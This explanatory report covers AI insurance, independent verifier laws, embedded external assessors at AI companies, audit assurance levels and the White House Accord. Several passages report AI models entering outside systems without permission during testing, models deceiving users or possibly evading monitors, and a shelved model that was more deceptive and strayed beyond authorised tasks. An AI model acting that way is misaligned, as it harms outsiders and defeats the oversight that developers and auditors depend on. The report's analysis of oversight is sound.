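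Suppose a lender buys software that checks loan documents and is supposed to be 95% accurate. The lender's insurance policy pays $100,000 for every percentage point below that. If a check of 2,000 documents finds 93% accuracy, the lender receives $200,000. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or wait for a borrower to sue. The insurer gets useful data every time somebody measures the software's accuracy, even if the software made no expensive mistakes.

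The contract has to specify who chooses the documents, who marks the answers and how much to allow for chance. Software with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would score below 95% in nearly half of all samples. As with the recruitment tool, software can also score well overall and still make the mistakes that matter most, such as accepting every forged document.

Performance cover works best for narrow tasks with clear right answers. A single accuracy figure is harder to agree on for an agent that answers questions, issues refunds and changes customer records. An insurer usually needs to know about such an agent's worst mistakes as well as its average performance.

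### Will insurers make AI safer?

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University argue that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI risks "in ways that encourage firms to reduce those risks", as Trout quotes them. Their main evidence is the history of cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches.

According to CSIS, cyber insurers competed by lowering prices and covering more kinds of loss, while their security requirements stayed shallow and they enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks. Trout, who is more optimistic, concedes that after some breaches, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made lawsuits easier to defend, but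 it also made it harder for the company to learn from the attack.

Competition could weaken testing in the same way. In the refund example, the larger test saved the developer $47,000 a year. If another insurer accepted the smaller test and charged $80,000 to win the business, the saving would fall to $20,000. A developer that had to spend $30,000 on the larger test would then choose the less demanding insurer. The more cautious insurer would lose the customer, even if its rival later regretted the low price.

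Trout and colleagues accept that competition held back cyber insurers. They think market-wide minimum requirements could have spread multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) before ransomware attacks surged in 2020 and 2021. For AI, they want reinsurers and industry bodies to set such minimums early. Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, so a reinsurer that refused to back lax policies would have real influence.

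Trout also points out that cyber insurers have improved, and many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require certain protections. He argues that even crude prices, based only on a company's size, its sector and how widely it deploys AI, would help, because a company that used more AI would pay more. Such pricing might discourage reckless expansion, but a developer with excellent test results would pay the same as an otherwise similar competitor with none.

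CSIS blames cyber insurance's poor record on a lack of information. Insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems and didn't pool their data, so CSIS recommends independent verifiers and a national incident database for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardised incident data. Better information would let insurers price risk accurately, but they could still compete by asking customers for less.

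The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think concerns about whether AI is insurable will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about that. But although cyber insurance grew into a large business, Schwarcz and Wolff think it did little for security, so a bigger AI insurance market would not by itself prove them wrong.

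Many advocates of AI insurance would benefit from its growth. Trout works for AIUC, though he finished the research behind his reply to Schwarcz and Wolff before he joined, and AIUC didn't fund it. His co-authors on *Underwriting the Agent Economy* include employees of insurers, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. One of Anthropic's founders has invested in AIUC. The Geneva Association's members are the chief executives of insurance companies. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed independent verifiers, paid for the CSIS study that recommends them. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason to be careful with figures that outsiders can't check, such as the 90% estimate for silent cover.

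Whether insurers invest in prevention also depends on who is legally responsible for the harm. Trout's best example is workplace injuries in the United States. In the 1910s the law made employers pay for them regardless of fault, so insurers could no longer save much money by disputing blame. They sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories instead, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. He wants similar no-fault liability for AI catastrophes.

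AI companies' contracts currently shift much of the cost of failures to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A business that pays $50,000 a year and suffers a $2 million loss could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. It would have to buy its own insurance for the rest, and a higher premium would affect OpenAI only if the business switched to a safer model.

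## US laws on independent verification organisations

Insurance helps a developer pay for harm but leaves it legally responsible. Some US lawmakers have proposed rewarding good evidence differently, by giving a developer a stronger defence against lawsuits if its AI system passes an approved private body's checks. Supporters call these bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). California and Connecticut passed laws about them in 2026, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to use one.

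### The bargain

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor to schools. The state sets an outcome, such as a very low rate of replies that encourage self-harm, but leaves the testing to approved private verifiers, which each design their own tests. The company chooses a verifier, pays its fee and gives it access to the tutor. If the tutor passes, it gets a certificate, which helps the company if a family later sues. The verifier keeps testing the tutor and can withdraw the certificate, and the state can end its approval of a verifier that does poor work.

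The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the case for dividing the work this way. Legislators and agencies understand the most advanced systems less well than the companies building them, and fixed rules go out of date. Private verifiers are closer to the technology and have to compete for business, so they should be able to write better tests and update them faster.

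Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", including in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. In her version, developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, proposed a voluntary version in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. To give developers a reason to join, the law would protect certified developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

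The non-profit Fathom turned this approach into a model law. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which developers build the AI, independent organisations test it and the government decides what counts as safe. Developers that opt in get a certificate customers can trust and more certainty about their legal position. Legislators face a difficult choice about how much legal protection to offer.

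### One lawsuit under three rules

Suppose the company's tutor has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm. Victims who sue have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care, and they win half the time. For $150,000 a year, the company could do extra safety work that would halve the chance of an accident. This would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, so it is well worth doing.

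Suppose the company can get a certificate without doing the extra work. The certificate could have no legal effect, create a presumption of reasonable care, or give the company full immunity. Victims already have to prove carelessness in an ordinary negligence case, so a presumption helps the company mainly because victims must also overcome an official finding. Suppose the presumption cuts victims' chance of winning to 20%.

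| Effect of certificate | Expected damages without extra work | Expected damages with extra work | Cheapest choice | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500,000 | $250,000 | Do the work | $400,000 |
| Presumption | $200,000 | $100,000 | Skip the work | $200,000 |
| Full immunity | $0 | $0 | Skip the work | $0 |

The certificate is worth nothing to the company under the first rule, $200,000 a year under the second and $400,000 a year under the third. But as the certificate's value rises, the company gains less from further safety work. With a presumption or immunity, the company skips that work, and expected harm rises from $500,000 to $1 million a year.

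A strict verifier can prevent this by requiring the extra work before it issues a certificate. Excluding the price of the certificate, the company's total cost would then be $250,000 with a presumption and $150,000 with immunity. Without a certificate it would pay $400,000, so it would do the work and pay up to $150,000 for a certificate that gives a presumption, or up to $250,000 for one that gives immunity.

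The bargain can produce safety work that lawsuits alone would not. If the work cost $300,000, an uncertified company would skip it, because the work would save only $250,000 in damages. A strict verifier offering a presumption could still persuade the company to do the work, because the company's total cost would fall from $500,000 to $400,000 before the verifier's fee.

These figures assume that extra work doesn't affect the victims' chance of winning, but a careful company is also harder to sue successfully. That strengthens the incentive to take care when victims could still win in court, but full immunity removes it.

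### What survived in California

Under the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, the state attorney general would approve private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a page that includes official summaries of successive versions. Each certifier would need a plan for dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

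Legislators had removed the presumption by January 2026. A later version would have set up a seven-member state commission to write two kinds of standard, one for meeting California law and a tougher one for systems that went well beyond it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists Fathom as the bill's sponsor and technology trade associations among its opponents. Legislators then removed the commission and its standards.

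Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Some earlier commentary, including the AI Frontiers essay, describes the bill as having failed. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for approving verifiers. An applicant must show expertise in assessing AI risks and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

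The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for AI systems or require developers to hire a verifier. The agency could approve one verifier that proposes to measure how often an AI tutor encourages self-harm and another that proposes to review the company's internal controls, as long as both met its criteria. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to publish audit results.

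A small legal benefit remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury can consider the audit but doesn't have to presume anything from it. Suppose this lowers the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 45%. The company in the example would still do the extra safety work, and its expected damages would fall from $250,000 to $225,000 a year. The certificate would therefore be worth $25,000 a year, which may not cover the cost of a serious audit.

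California's rule therefore gives developers little reason to seek an audit, but it preserves nearly all of their reason to be careful. Because the provision concerns whether an audit took place, not whether the developer passed, victims might also be able to use a critical report against a company that released its product anyway.

Demand for audits may have to come from customers, insurers or other laws. Where practicable, the agency must accept audits that companies have already done to meet similar requirements. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with its own rules on independence.

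### Connecticut's pilot and the bill in Congress

Connecticut offers certified companies more help in court. Governor Ned Lamont signed its law on May 14, 2026, and the pilot begins on July 1, 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI. Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program* reports that the pilot will last four years. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers. Taking part is voluntary, and Fathom says the verifiers will check products against the state's safety standards.

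Accounts of the legal benefit differ in detail. AI Frontiers says that certification would help companies in court without fully shielding them, while Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* describes a "safe harbor" that gives participants a presumption. Both can be true if victims can rebut the presumption. In that case, Connecticut will be trying an approach close to the one California abandoned, and the strictness of its verifiers will matter much more.

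The federal FRONTIER Act would require some AI developers to undergo independent verification, rather than offering them legal protection for taking part. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, a Commerce Department official would license and oversee verifiers, and "very large frontier developers" would have to undergo continuing assessments by a verifier. PRIA, a service that summarises legislation, puts the threshold for that group at $5 billion in revenue.

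Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the revised bill still relies on independent verifiers and would let the government block dangerous models. Unlike parts of the July version, it would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally joined the bill.

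The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on each verifier's judgement. King, who supports the bill, explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that under the July version, verifiers would decide whether a developer's safety framework, if followed properly, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. A verifier could reasonably approve a framework without measuring how often the model's safeguards fail. Fathom argues that verifiers should use their own tools to examine the models themselves, much as a crash test examines a car.

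| Law or bill | Who takes part | Who approves verifiers | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, 2025 original | Volunteers | Attorney general | Presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 813, as enacted | Volunteers | Government Operations Agency | An audit a court may consider |
| Connecticut pilot | Volunteers | Consumer protection department | Help in court, short of immunity |
| FRONTIER Act, not yet law | Largest developers, by obligation | Commerce Department | Compliance with federal law |

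Fathom now favours compulsory verification for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, and voluntary verification for ordinary injuries and property damage. This division makes sense given the lawsuit example, because damages can influence a developer only up to the amount it can pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more.

### Paying your own examiner

The main objection to all these schemes is that the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier. In the lawsuit example, a company with a presumption would pay up to $150,000 for a strict certificate and up to $200,000 for a lenient one that let it skip the extra work. With full immunity, the lenient certificate would be worth $150,000 more than the strict one. These companies would therefore look for easier tests, although competition is supposed to produce better ones.

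California law lets verifiers accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. Verifiers must also manage conflicts of interest and be independent of those companies in their operations and management. But a company that gets a bad report can still hire a different verifier the next year, which gives verifiers an incentive to report favourably.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state pollution regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

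The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Roughly half, chosen at random, came under new rules. These plants were randomly assigned auditors, whom a central fund paid a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' pollution readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

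Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as a legal one. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad firms with good ones. Plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

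The experiment introduced the new rules together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or bonuses. It does show that a legal duty to hire an outside auditor can produce almost worthless evidence, and that changing how auditors are assigned and paid can fix much of the problem without replacing them with government inspectors.

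### From chimneys to AI models

AI verifiers have the same conflict of interest, and theirs could be worse. A Gujarat auditor who lost one plant as a client could look for work at hundreds of others. If only five companies were large enough to need federal verification, and each spent equally on it, a verifier that lost one would lose access to a fifth of the market.

Protection against a catastrophe is also harder to measure than pollution. Particulate pollution is a single quantity with a legal limit, and a second technician can measure it at the same chimney a few days later. There is no comparable measure of "adequate" protection. Two honest verifiers could disagree about the same model, so it may be impossible to tell a lenient verdict from a sincere one. And because catastrophes are rare, a bad certificate might never be discovered.

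Random assignment would also be harder. Assessing a model's ability to help with a biological weapon takes different expertise from assessing its ability to hack a bank, and there may be only one or two qualified teams for each. A regulator could instead assign verifiers by area of expertise and rotate them every few years, which would still take the choice away from the developer.

Spot checks carry over better where a verifier runs defined tests. Suppose a verifier reports the results of 200 tests and the government repeats 40 of them, chosen at random. If the verifier falsified ten results, the government has about a 90% chance of repeating at least one of those tests. If it falsified only the most important result, the chance is 20%. The government should therefore always repeat the most important tests and choose the rest at random. It would also have to run each test several times,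 because an AI system's answers can be inconsistent.

A test can be repeated only if someone has kept the original model version, questions and settings. Germer (2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act on these grounds in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, arguing that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

### Licences, pooled fees and bonuses

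Fathom wants bad verifiers to lose their licences, and praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke them when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Suppose a verifier makes $2 million a year in profit and would gain $500,000 by passing a bad developer. If losing its licence would cost it five years of profit, or $10 million, a 5% chance of losing it would cancel out the gain.

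That calculation assumes the government would really withdraw a verifier's approval. If Connecticut approved five verifiers and one of them checked half the companies in the pilot, withdrawing that verifier's approval could leave those companies without certificates through no fault of their own. Financial auditing has a similar problem. Since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its work for the energy company Enron, four firms have audited most large US companies, and regulators have had reason to avoid losing another. According to PRIA, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have had a congressional watchdog monitor whether there were enough verifiers.

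The regulator also needs staff who can tell good work from bad. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the July version on this point. If the regulator lacked such staff, verifiers would know that it would rarely carry out spot checks or withdraw licences.

Pooled fees address the conflict more directly. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the government or another independent body would choose and pay each verifier, as in Gujarat. Fathom reports that Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against seeking out lenient evaluators. OpenAI's proposal would let developers hire their own auditors, which Fathom considers the weakest of the arrangements it compares. Some developers already give outside assessors access voluntarily, on terms they negotiate.

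A drawback of pooling is that if developers can't choose their verifiers, verifiers have less reason to compete by inventing better tests. That competition was a main argument for using private bodies, and the government would have to replace it with a payment rule that rewards good work.

*Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper on regulatory markets by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, studies such rules using evolutionary game theory. In its model, companies and private regulators gradually copy whatever earns others the most. One obvious rule, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, can fail badly in this model.

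A simplified example shows why. Suppose developers behave safely when they know their verifier is careful and cut corners when it isn't. A careful check costs a verifier 10 more than a quick one, and the bounty is 50. The careful verifier earns no bounty because its developers are behaving safely and there is nothing to find. The quick verifier's developers are unsafe, but it misses the danger and earns no bounty either. The quick verifier ends up 10 ahead because its check costs less, so other verifiers copy it, and developers have less and less reason to be safe.

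Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", which pay every regulator unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Suppose the payment is 50 and the government discovers 40% of missed dangers. Careful work then pays better, because the careful verifier keeps 50 − 10 = 40 after the cost of its checks, while the quick one can expect 0.6 × 50 = 30.

The result depends on the government's own checks. In this example, the government has to discover more than 20% of missed dangers, because below that the quick verifier earns more. A larger payment would lower the threshold, and with a payment of 200, discovering just over 5% would be enough. Governments that can't check much could therefore pay more, though even a large payment won't help with dangers they can't discover.

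### Making developers buy insurance instead

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the verifier with an insurer by legally requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that covers a dangerous system has to pay the claims, whereas a verifier collects its fee whether or not anyone gets hurt.

In the lawsuit example with no legal protection, the extra safety work costs $150,000 and lowers expected claims by $250,000. An insurer would gain from requiring the work, even if it had to cut the premium by $150,000 to cover the developer's cost. The developer still chooses its insurer and pays the premium, but an insurer that attracts customers by being lenient loses money in the long run.

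Insurers have a reason to demand safety only if developers remain liable. With a presumption of reasonable care, the extra work would lower claims by just $100,000, so neither the insurer nor the developer would want to pay for it. Full immunity would leave no claims to insure against. A legislature that relies on insurers would undermine them by also giving certified developers strong protection from lawsuits.

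Compulsory insurance would stop companies from going without cover, as they can now, but it would not solve the market's other problems, such as scarce data on losses and competition between insurers to ask fewer questions. If verifiers produced reliable tests, insurers could use them to price the risk, and an insurer that hired the verifier itself would want accurate results.

The largest harms are the hardest to insure. If a developer had to carry $1 billion of insurance and an accident did $50 billion of damage, the insurer would pay only 2% of the cost, so it would have too little reason to prevent the accident. US nuclear law reduces this problem by requiring each reactor operator to carry about $500 million of insurance and all operators to contribute if an accident at any reactor costs more than that. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about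 the quality of its competitors' safety tests as well as its own.

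## Outside assessors at the leading AI companies

No US federal law requires AI developers to let outsiders examine their unreleased models, but Anthropic and OpenAI both began doing so in autumn 2026. They offered workspace, equipment and access to internal systems to research groups that test AI models, and agreed to let them publish reports. The terms, which the companies negotiated themselves, differ a good deal in how much assessors can see and how freely they can write about it.

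### Why a company would invite scrutiny

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal, which describes this access as the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development. A company that slows down alone loses ground, and it can't tell whether a competitor that made the same promise is keeping it, but evaluators inside every company could check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access on September 12.

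Public trust is another motive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors. Evaluators can see that information and publish their conclusions about it. Customers, investors and insurers could use those conclusions too.

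Companies also expect regulation. The EU's code of practice already commits signatories to using independent evaluators in most cases, and bills in Congress would go further. A developer that starts using outside assessors early can influence what they do before a legislature decides it.

Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. Because tests can affect outsiders, it is hard to argue that testing is a private matter.

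Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A company may use a model internally for months before release, and the danger during that time depends on both the model and the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, cites a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The incident arose too early in development for tests of the finished model to have caught it.

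### Five arrangements compared

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has the widest access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. METR had run a smaller version of this arrangement earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer.

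OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. Each has a narrower task, and OpenAI decides what each needs to see.

| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Assess the risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
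| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact and request delays |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |
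| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | Researchers working within OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results.)

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, a non-profit research lab, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Staff need OpenAI's approval to take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

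The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will test at least one. If it found that the internal model deceived its users and that a released model didn't, the public would read only about the released one. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company would still learn of the deception.

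Apollo's agreement has a different limit, which applies to what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its employees reveal. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

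*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but if an assessor finds evidence that a model misleads people, customers might not learn of it until they already rely on the model.

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share this criticism. Mowshowitz thinks the programme breaks Altman's pledge but is still worth having, because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to hire them. He has doubts about Goodfire's role, which he compares to contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered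 buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. These ties would trouble a financial auditor, but METR has still published criticism of Anthropic, and its reviews are the best evidence so far of what outside assessors can add.

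### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report.

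Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see which weaknesses Anthropic fixed only after an outsider noticed them.

The next report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), includes a long argument about misalignment. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models probably can't hide strong abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. In October, three METR researchers assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit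 to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

That distinction matters because a model that shares its developers' goals could stay safe as it becomes more capable, while the argument that a model isn't clever enough to cause a disaster weakens with each new version. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement with Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that its models are safe.

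They reached these conclusions without embedded access, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the public version omitted led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

METR had much more information for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and it said the August report understated how much research was speeding up. In the wider assessment that includes this review,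 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

Anthropic told investors five days later that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's findings may have encouraged this, but Anthropic had warned before METR published that it was close to the threshold, and METR was writing about existing models rather than future ones.

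### How much an assessor takes on trust

These reviews differ in how far METR had to rely on Anthropic's word, which readers need to know to judge them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to describe this reliance. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, assumes less and looks beyond a single system to the whole company.

| Level | What the auditor must take on trust | Status in January 2026 |
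|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company tells it about a particular system | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because it sees more non-public information and examines risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Little enough that it can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

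Suppose a model deceives its users in one of every 1,000 tasks, and an auditor would recognise the deception on reading the transcript. If the company chooses which 3,000 transcripts to hand over, finding no deception in them proves little, because the company could have left out the deceptive ones. If the auditor instead draws 3,000 at random from the company's log, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one case, provided the log is complete. To check that, the auditor would need a separate record to compare with the log, such as the amount of computing power the company used.

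By this reasoning, Transluce's pilot is near the bottom of the scale, because OpenAI selects the tests that Transluce will review. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. Nobody can yet meet the requirements of AAL-4, so even the best current assessment could miss a determined attempt to deceive the assessor.

An accurate finding can also go out of date quickly, because developers update models, add tools and change safeguards. METR's November review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it covered. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, an auditor might certify that a company's monitor catches 95% of staged attacks by the current model. That finding would expire when the company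 replaced the model, because the new one might be better at avoiding the monitor.

Repeating a full audit after every update would be impractical. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic, thorough reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes decisions, and automated checks of things that change daily. A major release or serious incident would trigger an extra review.

### The White House Accord

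Six companies have promised to hire outside assessors. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control.

For example, a monitor that watches for models trying to hack other systems belongs to the first layer, internal controls. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the monitor works and that staff fix any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

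The original two pages had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

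The order of these dates is awkward, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. If the auditor helps write those standards, it will later be judging its own work. If each company writes its own standards alone, a company with low standards will meet them more easily than one with high standards, and both can announce that they passed. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

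The Accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but for now a company that misses a deadline faces no fine under the Accord. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit might still face a deception case like the FTC's against Workado.

Professional auditors have criticised gaps in the Accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to make the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring a firm to review a few controls the firm had helped design, just as it could by opening its systems to experts with no stake in the result. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships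 and publish the limits of their work.

Her company, Schellman, sells AI assurance and stands to gain from such rules, as do its established competitors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible market "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut". Depending on how policymakers wrote them, qualification rules could also shut out research groups such as METR, which know a great deal about AI models but don't work like accounting firms. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary. Her criticism of the Accord is easy to check, because the definitions she asks for are missing.

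OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of how it meets its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which shows how little the Accord demands. A developer could meet the requirement for an outside evaluator with a pilot of a few weeks that covers only what the developer chose to show.

### A model that OpenAI held back

Evidence is worth little if the company ignores it. In the clearest recent case of a test changing a decision, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

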